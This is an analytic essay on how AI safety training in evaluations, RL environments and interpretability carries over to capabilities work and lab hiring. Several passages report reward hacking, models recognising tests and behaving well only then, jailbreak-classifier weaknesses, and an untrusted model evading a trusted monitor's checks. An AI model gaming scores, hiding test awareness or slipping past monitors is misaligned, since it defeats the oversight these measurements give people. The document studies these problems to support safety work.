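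Evaluation code needs little change to be used for training. Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of reinforcement learning (RL) environments, calls environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing": a dataset, the software that runs the agent, and scoring rules. In its verifiers library, developers can use the same task definition, which holds the prompt, tools, metrics and rewards, to test or train a model. Developers still have to connect the evaluation to a training system, and Thinking Machines' *RL Training with Tinker + Environments Hub (Verifiers)* gives a recipe for doing this with any text-based environment in Prime Intellect's collection. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* shows how to run an Inspect task from inside a framework for RL environments.

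Making the tasks good enough to train on takes more work. For an article in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and smaller AI companies. The quality these people mentioned most consistently was resistance to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, models asked to fix a bug have looked up the solution in later versions of the same code.

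The hacking evaluation has a similar weakness. Its scorer passes any submission that contains the flag, so an agent could pass by submitting the contents of every file it can open, without recognising the flag. Someone reading the evaluation logs would probably notice and correct the score, but training against the same scorer would reinforce the behaviour.

The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. A task that every model fails is useful in an evaluation because it shows a limit, but a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no training signal. Several people Barber and Denain questioned wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of four attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and even a group of 64 contains none 27% of the time. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, developers may drop the task for harder ones. Much of the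 set would already be too easy for training the agent that passed 70 of 100 challenges.

Training needs many tasks too, and Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite Mechanize's estimate that labs spend around $2,400 on computing per task in RL training, so a bad task can waste more than it cost to write. The lab also needs fresh tasks to test the trained model, since a high score on the old ones may only show that the model has learned those particular machines.

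### Tests that became training targets

The startup Halluminate has built its business on testing models on financial tasks, finding where they fail and building environments aimed at those failures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). In August 2026 the company released a benchmark of 88 tasks on checking a company before buying it, and the best of seven frontier models averaged 51%.

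That test was commercial from the start. Prime Intellect offers a closer parallel to safety work. It has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks and on AI research tasks, including training a small language model as fast as possible. Safety evaluators measure skill at AI research because a model that is good at it might speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control, but a lab may want to train the same skill in order to make faster progress.

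Public cases of a lab training on its safety team's own test of a dangerous capability to raise the score are harder to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because labs keep their training priorities confidential, and Barber and Denain found that environment companies often don't know how customers use what they sell.

Safety researchers worry about their tests ending up in training data. When Barnes, an alignment researcher, was collecting hard tasks for agents, one offer to a potential contributor included payment for not publishing a task anywhere a training run might pick it up. A published test can become useless for measuring danger even if nobody deliberately trains on it.

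### The market for environments

Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities. They cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Actual spending may have been much lower. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, Wing VC estimated that Anthropic's purchases from coding and computer-use vendors were tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Fivefold growth from $50 million, for example, would reach $250 million, a quarter of the $1 billion. Wing VC had little reason to guess low, because it has invested in an environment company, Bespoke Labs. That company's $40 million funding round also included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises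 $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

By late 2026 the sums were larger. In December, Shao (2026) reported in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* on a Paris company that turns corporate emails and project files into RL environments. It had grown from three people in June to about 30. Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that its customers included four of the top five American labs with closed models and that its annualised revenue had passed the mid-eight figures. Scale AI, a much bigger supplier of training data, wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

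These figures come from the companies themselves, and Ooak's $100 million is an extrapolation from two months of sales. Shao also reports talk of a bubble, because labs may need fewer examples if models can apply what they learn from one task to related ones. But there is real demand for a product that resembles what evaluation engineers make.

Revenue is a poor guide to the number of jobs, however. Halluminate had nine employees, so if its revenue was around $50 million a year, it made more than $5 million per employee. Much of the work goes to outside experts, such as the deal professionals who wrote and reviewed the 88 tasks.

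### Which skills carry over

Skills in statistics and in building scaffolds, sandboxes and scorers carry over almost completely. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* explains that Inspect also provides a common way to call different models, with caching and logging. Even a team with no interest in testing could therefore use parts of the library.

An environment founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and skilled prompting matter more than machine learning skills for creating good tasks. An ARENA graduate could build a simulated trading terminal but might not know what a banker would do with it. One researcher thought the best people for the work were probably those who had made benchmarks that others use. Some experienced safety evaluators fit that description, but a week of exercises is not enough to qualify someone.

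Threat modelling carries over less well. It requires knowing how attackers work and what stops them, and little of that knowledge helps with an agent that handles refunds or spreadsheets. The habit of imagining how a system could fail is still of some use, because a product team has to do the same for its agent.

Testing for dangerous-capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a lab promises stronger safeguards, requires different statistics because a safety team needs to know whether a model can ever succeed, while a product team mostly cares about the usual result. If an agent fails all 100 hacking challenges, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, yet an agent with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would get in at least once about 95% of the time. Safety evaluators therefore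 work hard to draw out a model's best performance, and choosing the threshold takes a judgement about harm that no product test requires.

Tests for deception are more specialised still. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, adding more tasks of the same kind will make the result more precise but still misleading. The evaluator has to make the test look like ordinary use, or find evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Rewarding the model for passing such a test can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to recognise the test instead of learning to be honest.

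One commercially valuable part of this work is catching models that cheat on tests, known as reward hacking. Buyers of environments say they need this skill most. Months of practice at it may be worth more to a lab than knowledge of Inspect, which a competent programmer can learn from the documentation.

### Whether better measurement favours safety

Defenders of this training can reply that better measurement helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Labs already learn a good deal from customers and sales about whether their models are useful. These sources don't show whether a model could help someone break into a hospital, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching, so an additional evaluator should make more difference on those questions. A well-guarded test of hacking ability can also give a lab or a government grounds to delay a release without making the next model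 better at hacking.

Most of the demand for this kind of work is for training. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. This is one person's estimate, from a company that sells environments, and labs may build many of their benchmarks themselves. It suggests that an evaluator who leaves safety would find the most buyers in training, but it does not show that safety tests usually end up as rewards.

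The reply works well for the tests, especially those that stay private, but less well for the people who write them. An engineer who leaves a safety institute for a company that builds training environments brings the skill of writing tasks that models can't cheat on, and leaves the institute with one fewer person to write its private tests. If good environments are as much of a bottleneck as Barber and Denain report, that engineer could do more for capabilities than another graduate who knows PPO.

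## Interpretability tools

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass an evaluation, so safety researchers also look for evidence in the numbers it computes while producing its output. Fellows who learn to do this become fluent in transformer code, learn particular tools, and may develop judgement about what a finding shows. Product and capabilities teams gain most from the fluency in code and much less from the tools, apart from classifiers that need little compute, which Anthropic and Google already use.

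### Inside a small transformer

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In the smallest GPT-2, the vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector. The model predicts the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer.

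An MLP consists of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector of its own. Researchers also use "activations" for all the intermediate numbers in the network, which software normally discards. TransformerLens, a library that ARENA teaches, keeps them:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The refund never came")
x = cache["resid_post", 6][0, -1]
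```

The second line takes the 768 numbers for the last token after the seventh layer (the count starts at zero). It picks them out of a block whose three dimensions are prompts, tokens and positions in the vector. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) describes working through the exercises alone and getting stuck mostly on the shapes of such blocks, not on the mathematics.

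Skill in building transformers and recording their activations carries over completely. Code for training or serving a language model uses the same components, and engineers who train models also record activations, for instance to find the layer where numbers grow too large. ARENA's participants were also most confident in this area. In summer 2026, they rated their confidence after the course at 9.2 out of 10 for building a one-layer transformer and 7.9 for identifying circuits. But most machine learning engineers can already build transformers and record activations, so the benefit to a lab is that a recruit needs less training.

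### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe estimates some property of a text from the model's activations:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the probe, $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. To train the probe, a fellow collects activations from labelled texts and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels, leaving the language model unchanged.

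Suppose the property is hostility, and the vectors have three numbers instead of 768. Training has produced $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. For a text with $x = (1.5, 0.4, 0.8)$, the weighted sum is 3 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 3. Adding $b$ gives 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, so the probe gives an 88% probability that the text is hostile.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. One common recipe takes the average activation on hostile texts and subtracts the average on calm ones:

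$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{hostile}} - \bar{x}_{\text{calm}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Subtracting the second average, (0.4, 0.9, 0.6), from the first, (1.4, 0.5, 0.8), gives the steering vector $v$, (1.0, −0.4, 0.2). Setting the strength $\alpha$ to −1 moves the text's vector from (1.5, 0.4, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.8, 0.6), and the probe's probability falls to 0.38. The later layers then use the altered vector, and the reply may come out calmer. The fellow still has to read the replies, because the probability can fall without the tone changing, and a large $\alpha$ tends to produce garbled text.

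### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Probes and steering vectors need someone to choose the concept in advance. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find concepts without labels. They had noticed that single neurons often respond to unrelated things, and the usual explanation was superposition: a network with more concepts than neurons overlaps them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from a company that sells interpretability, describes an SAE as essentially a two-layer network with a penalty that favours sparsity:

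$$f = \text{ReLU}(Ex + c), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + d$$

$E$ and $D$ are matrices, $c$ and $d$ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is usually much longer than $x$, perhaps 24,576 numbers when $x$ has 768, as in GPT-2. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalising large or numerous entries in $f$, so only a few are active for any token. Researchers call the entries in $f$ features, and try to name each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

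A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. One ARENA exercise uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 tends to complete with "Mary". To find the circuit responsible, a fellow can run a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, then replace one component's activations with those from the first run. If the prediction moves from "John" back towards "Mary", that component contributes to the behaviour.

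Tracing features requires more tools. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces every layer of GPT-2 with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that learn to imitate a component's output. Covering the whole model requires three transcoder designs. The resulting circuit describes the replacement model, so a fellow has to check that the original model works the same way.

### Cheap classifiers on activations

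Linear probes are the simplest of these tools and have the best-documented commercial use. Labs screen conversations for help with weapons or hacking, and the obvious way is to have a second language model read everything. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind needed 23.7% more computing. The new version runs a linear probe on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger check, which adds about 1%. On a hypothetical computing bill of $100 million a year, the difference would be more than $22 million.

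Probes account for only part of the saving in compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first built a classifier that was more robust but used more compute. Screening in two stages, along with other improvements, cut that classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4, and adding probes cut it by a further factor of eight. On a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers and used almost no compute. Combining the two could work better than using either alone.

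Fine-tuning is still a strong alternative to probes. Anthropic earlier tested both probes and partly fine-tuned models. The best method added one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares probes with prompting for detecting requests for help with hacking. Its overall error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

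| Classifier | Overall error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 13% | 34% |
| Google's selected probe | 2.64% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 55% | 42% |
| Plain linear probe | 6.18% | 99% | 48% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted model. When Google used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than with Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

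The bottom row is closest to what a beginner would build. A plain probe averages its score over all tokens, so it can miss a short attack in a long prompt. If ten tokens score +8 and the 990 surrounding tokens of harmless code score −2, the average is −1.9 and the probe misses the attack. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which here would be +8. It also uses a small network to weight the tokens. Training the probe on long prompts instead also works, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much.

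Someone who has trained a probe at a bootcamp could follow this reasoning and help with the work. It is less clear whether a lab needs many such people. Google also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, to search for probe designs, and the system's best design was statistically indistinguishable from the researchers' own.

The case for probes is weaker outside the labs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) concludes that asking the model is reasonable when compute is not a constraint, and that probes can do much better given enough training data. A company with few labelled examples and modest traffic would probably start with a prompt. A company that rents a closed model usually cannot use probes, because it receives the model's text but not its activations.

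The main proven use of probes is therefore both product work and safety work. A fellow who builds them at a lab makes the model cheaper to serve and makes it easier for the lab to afford a safeguard.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering has done much worse against standard alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive with either.

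*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts that result. SAEs came close to LoRA on the same benchmark when researchers chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure. This makes SAEs viable for steering but gives up much of their original appeal, which was finding concepts without labels. Even then, they only nearly match LoRA, an established method that most post-training engineers already know.

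Steering can also have side effects. When Anthropic steered features that seemed related to gender bias, age bias sometimes changed as well. But one "neutrality" feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without much harm to the abilities Anthropic tested. Still, product teams usually add a sentence to the model's instructions instead, which any employee can do and later remove.

### Debugging, and the companies that sell it

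The case for interpretability is stronger when prompting and fine-tuning can't answer the question, such as why a model did something alarming. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. The tool helped diagnose unwanted behaviour and revealed cases in which Claude had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. In a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool beat the baselines.

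Demand for such work is growing inside Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a shift towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become less informative. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), co-written by ARENA's founder Callum McDougall, explains the move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. The team had already published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks.

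Most product bugs don't require interpretability tools. If an AI refund agent invents a policy, an engineer can rewrite its instructions, fine-tune it on correct answers and add the case to the regression tests. Knowing which of the model's internal features were active helps only if those fixes keep failing.

Goodfire, founded in 2024 according to Contrary Research, is betting that companies will want interpretability tools. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, its co-founder Eric Ho said that people need to "understand, edit and debug" models. He hoped developers would be able to design a model intentionally instead of just growing it from data. Both publishers are investment firms, and a sales pitch is weak evidence that customers get more from these tools than from a good prompt. If Ho's hope came true, though, interpretability would become one of the most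 valuable capabilities skills a fellow could have.

### The return to neurons

The podcast's introduction credited Goodfire with disentangling superposition. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that there had been much less to disentangle. Cammarata contends that researchers misread the best-known examples of superposition and can study neurons directly, without first training an SAE. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, in an older model and with cruder tools.

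Others had begun to return to neurons before the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAEs, and traced circuits through them directly (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) that November. Its researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a Qwen model they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents ran experiments to describe individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

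Later that month, an Anthropic fellow and a researcher at the company tested the idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so there is still a commercial reason to use probes.

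The wider claim remains in dispute, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A large model may therefore have readable parts but too many for people to read.

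The dispute is a reason not to tie a fellowship course to one tool. Three of ARENA's 12 interpretability exercise sets have SAEs in their titles. The software changes quickly too. Between the end of August and 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model internals, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), a new interpretability engine, an improved "lens" for reading activations, and a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

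Fluency in running interpretability experiments lasts longer than knowledge of a particular method, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Do we need sparsity afterall* describes a MATS applicant's 20-hour project that used TransformerLens to alter neuron activations in a small Gemma model, without any SAE. Someone who had learned on SAEs could switch to neurons in days, because recording an activation, changing it and measuring the effect work the same way for a neuron as for an SAE feature.

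### Judgement about what a finding shows

Judgement is harder to teach, and even experts with good tools misinterpret what they find. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. The observation was sound, but it didn't support their conclusion.

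A fellow with good judgement would ask what else could explain a result. For example, a hostility probe may have learned to detect swear words, and would then miss a polite threat. The fellow would also test the obvious alternative early, as Wu and colleagues did when they compared SAEs with a prompt. Any research team benefits from making that comparison before working for six months on the complicated method. But good training in evaluations teaches much the same habit. Five weeks of exercises with known answers can only begin to develop it.

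Interpretability training probably transfers less than training in fine-tuning or evaluation. An engineer can adapt a safety RL run or evaluation for commercial use by changing little more than the tasks and the scoring. Most product teams have no such ready use for a sparse autoencoder or a circuit, and simpler methods usually perform better where researchers have compared them. Probes are the exception, but they take little time to learn. An interpretability fellow may still be very employable, mostly because of programming and experimental skills that the other subjects also teach.

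This judgement would be weaker if a product company showed, on its own task, that steering or editing neurons beat both a well-written prompt and fine-tuning at similar cost. It would also be weaker if interpretability fellows had a record of becoming useful on post-training teams as quickly as fellows who had specialised in RL. The most important evidence against it would be a lab tracing a weakness, for example in mathematical reasoning, to its internal cause and using that knowledge to train a better model. Publishing such methods would speed up capabilities work even if every interpretability fellow stayed in safety.

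## What labs look for when they hire

In 2026, Anthropic opened its safety fellowship to people who would work on making its Claude models more capable. This is the most direct evidence on whether labs hire for the skills that fellowships teach.

### Anthropic's fellowship expands

Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows in its 2025 pilot, mainly mid-career technical people moving into safety research. The programme still aimed to bring people into safety research in January 2026, when applications closed for the May and July cohorts. Anthropic sought people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" who wanted to do safety research full time.

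By June, Anthropic had expanded the programme to five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, ML systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. It gave the success of the safety programme as the reason. The stated aim also broadened, from accelerating AI safety research to fostering "AI research and engineering talent". Applicants had to care about making AI safe and beneficial for society, and be excited about empirical AI research of any kind.

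Anthropic expected "significant overlap in the types of skills and responsibilities" across the five workstreams. Applicants could state a preference, but by default Anthropic considered everyone for all five. An applicant hoping to do safety research could therefore have been offered a job working on RL.

Anthropic should know which skills its own teams share, so its claim of "significant overlap" is better evidence than an outsider's comparison of syllabuses. But the overlap might be little more than good Python. The table compares the safety fellowship in the January posting with the RL workstream in the June one.

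| | Safety | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Scalable oversight; robustness and AI control; models deliberately trained to misbehave; interpretability; AI welfare | Tools to improve training data; how models generalise; RL environments to make Claude more capable; RL environments for safety tasks; RL algorithms |
| Firm requirements | Fluent Python; free to work full time | The same |
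| Background | Computer science, mathematics, physics, cybersecurity or a related field | Computer science, mathematics or physics |
| Way of working | Implements ideas quickly; communicates clearly | The same, plus a balance between exploration and engineering rigour |
| Experience with models | Machine learning research projects; work with language models | Training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models |
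| Engineering experience | Deep learning frameworks; managing experiments; open-source contributions | Complex machine learning systems; large distributed systems; debugging training runs |

The hiring criteria for the two workstreams are much the same until the last row. An engineer who suits the RL workstream would probably meet most of the safety criteria, except experience in a safety research area. A safety researcher is less likely to meet the RL criteria, because someone can do excellent work on interpretability without ever using a large distributed system.

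The projects differ more than the qualifications do. Only the RL environments for safety tasks would fit in both columns. Several of the others contribute directly to capabilities work. In its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)*, Anthropic credits the hiring team, which leads its RL research, with significant effects on the coding ability and autonomy of two earlier Claude models.

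A project can also count as both safety research and engineering work. In January, Anthropic cited a project in which AI agents found ways to steal $4.6 million from blockchain contracts as an example of past safety research. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a job board's copy of Anthropic's posting for January 2027, gives the same project as an example of engineering-heavy work for ML systems fellows. Alwin Peng, who co-mentored the project, is one of that workstream's two potential mentors.

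### Separate applications and job offers

Anthropic described some of the new projects as "capabilities-focused". In June, an organisation called Constellation handled all the applications and ran the Berkeley workspace. It gave programme support only to fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic supported the capabilities fellows directly. Anthropic was working on separate applications for the two groups.

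That separation seems to have happened in the autumn. On 1 September, USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, still advertised all five tracks together and sent students to a single page. By October, according to WFH.team, applicants for ML systems and RL had their own form. Anthropic no longer named Constellation in its text or promised to consider people for every workstream. It had also given the economics and policy workstream its own application.

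Separate application forms make it less likely that someone who applies to do safety work will be recruited into a capabilities project. But the two kinds of work still require similar skills, and the qualifications for RL fellows haven't changed.

Anthropic reports that 25 to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. In January it had put the figure at over 40%. Anthropic published both figures before any RL fellow could have finished, since the expanded programme's first cohort started in July at the earliest. The figures measure how often Anthropic wanted to keep people it had chosen for safety and security research, and most of those who joined may well have stayed in safety. They don't measure how much the fellowship taught, because applicants go through technical assessments, interviews and a reference check before they start, and many might have been employable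 already.

### What Anthropic asks of its engineers

Ordinary job advertisements are a better guide to what a lab needs from staff on full salaries. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* role is on the team that turns base models into the versions of Claude that customers use. The London role paid £270,000 to £340,000 a year. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still advertising the American role at $350,000 to $500,000.

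Anthropic lists ten signs that a candidate might suit this job, and six of them are, word for word, the six criteria specific to the RL fellowship. Recruiters reuse text, so the match may be partly a matter of convenience, but keeping all six would be odd if the RL mentors wanted a very different sort of person. The company seems to be looking for fellows who could become post-training engineers.

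Anthropic's June 2026 job advert for a *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* lists pay of $320,000 to $485,000. The engineer designs tests of Claude's reasoning, knowledge, agentic behaviour and safety, and keeps hundreds of evaluations running on models still in training. If a score suddenly drops, the engineer may have a few hours to find out whether the model, the data, the evaluation software or the infrastructure caused it.

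The next table sets the requirements of both jobs against ARENA's syllabus.

| What Anthropic wants | Which job | What ARENA offers |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Both | Daily practice |
| Deep learning frameworks | Post-training | PyTorch throughout |
| RLHF and related methods | Post-training | About a week of RL, on small models |
| Designing tests, datasets and scoring | Evaluations | About a week |
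| Prompting and agent scaffolds | Evaluations | Exercises on building agents |
| Statistics and experimental design | Evaluations | Some, though participants wanted more |
| Debugging live training runs | Both | Very little |
| Distributed systems | Both | No unit since 2023 |
| Responding to incidents at short notice | Both | None |

ARENA prepares people well for the items in the upper half of the table. It also prepares them for how Anthropic's evaluations team works, since the team would like candidates to enjoy pair programming and ARENA's participants spend their days doing it.

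Much of what ARENA teaches would strengthen an application that already met Anthropic's minimum qualifications, but would not qualify a beginner. For the evaluations job, Anthropic prefers but does not require experience with prompting, scaffolding, evaluation metrics and statistics. It requires experience with distributed systems, data pipelines or other infrastructure that has to be reliable at scale, and a willingness to be on call during training runs. For the post-training job, it requires distributed computing and prefers senior engineers who have already worked on frontier systems.

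Neither advertisement lists interpretability among its qualifications. By Kaieda's count, ARENA's chapter on transformers and interpretability is by far the longest, with 12 of the 33 exercise sets, while RL and evaluations have five each. The transformer exercises would help in either job, but nothing in the advertisements suggests that learning about circuits would.

These comparisons suggest that the course's value to a lab depends heavily on who takes it. An engineer who has spent eight years keeping a bank's payment systems running already knows distributed systems and on-call work, but may never have trained a neural network. A few weeks of RL and evaluations could teach that engineer much of what was missing. A new mathematics graduate could complete the same exercises just as well and still lack most of the skills in the bottom three rows. The worry about subsidising capabilities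 work is therefore most serious for experienced engineers, the people Anthropic's pilot was mainly meant to bring into safety.

All of these advertisements come from Anthropic, and other labs may weigh the same skills differently. Advertisements also tend to describe an ideal candidate. Anthropic urges people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, so presumably some successful applicants don't.

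### Production jobs and internal hiring

MATS has interviewed employers in two rounds. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* draws on 31 conversations from the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting half an hour to two hours. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders.

The later interviews suggest that moving from a fellowship to a lab's production team is difficult. At frontier labs, safety research and production work are distinct jobs. A researcher might discover a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often, but someone else has to build it into the model customers use without making that model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, people cannot study this work outside a frontier lab, and it takes senior engineering skills that usually come from years in industry.

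Labs fill many of these production jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. Fellows from outside have a better chance at safety research roles, especially if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluations, or a strong commitment to the mission. On this account, fellows' skills are most likely to get them hired for the work the fellowship was meant to prepare them for.

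This is useful evidence that moving into product work isn't easy, but it is weaker evidence about capabilities research. MATS asked about the needs of AI safety, and the production jobs it describes involve putting safety measures into products. A manager hiring for an RL research team might have given different answers. MATS also calls its report a synthesis of impressions. Its 23 interviews were spread over labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies, so probably only a handful of interviewees hired for frontier labs. MATS also has an interest in the subject, since its donors pay for safety researchers.

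Anthropic's RL workstream recruits outsiders for capabilities projects, officially "regardless of previous experience", but it favours people who already resemble post-training engineers. Its fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, so they get little practice with Anthropic's production code. Together with the MATS interviews, this suggests that experienced engineers can move into capabilities work fairly easily once they know some machine learning, while people whose main experience is a bootcamp usually can't.

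Fellows can also move into production teams more slowly, through internal hiring. A fellow who joins a lab's safety team will learn the company's systems, and after a year or two will be one of the insiders those teams like to hire.

### A shortage of mentors

Junior people have trouble getting hired in safety as well. In *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), AIS Hiring Snapshot collected all 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Anthropic's share of early-career jobs was nearly the same.

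The 6% is based on a strict definition, which counted a job as early-career only if its title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior", or its description asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 11 of the 69 jobs gave a minimum number of years (the median was four), so some of the others may have been open to a strong beginner. But organisations fill many jobs through personal contacts without advertising them, and AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that this makes entry harder than its figures show.

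MATS traces the problem to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, and an organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm its senior staff. Employers therefore choose people who need very little supervision. Some large organisations had the capacity to take more people, but internal headcount limits prevented it.

Employers who need to avoid hiring mistakes want to know how a candidate works in practice. MATS found that the most important hiring signal was having worked with the candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Credentials, interviews and even publications counted for less. Professors' references were of little use because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

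So a fellowship teaches the fellow skills and gives the employer information about them. Anthropic, for example, pays its fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months and spends $15,000 a month on computing for each. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow before benefits and mentors' time, a little over a third of the lowest annual salary in the American post-training advertisement. In return, the company gets a research project and four months to assess someone it may want to hire.

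Employers disagreed about how long a trial period should last. Some found three months too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. MATS also proposes that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as independence, speed and communication. This evaluation could also help a fellow get a capabilities job if the hiring team trusted the mentor, who may be a colleague if the lab runs its own fellowship.

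### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts the people safety organisations need into three archetypes. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage and support other people's research.

Suppose a Connector proposes that developers could use a powerful but untrusted model safely if a weaker, trusted model checked its work. Iterators would build the two-model system, test dozens of ways the untrusted model could evade the checks, and report which ones worked. An Amplifier would find them computing time, keep the project on schedule and explain the results to a government office that was thinking of requiring such checks.

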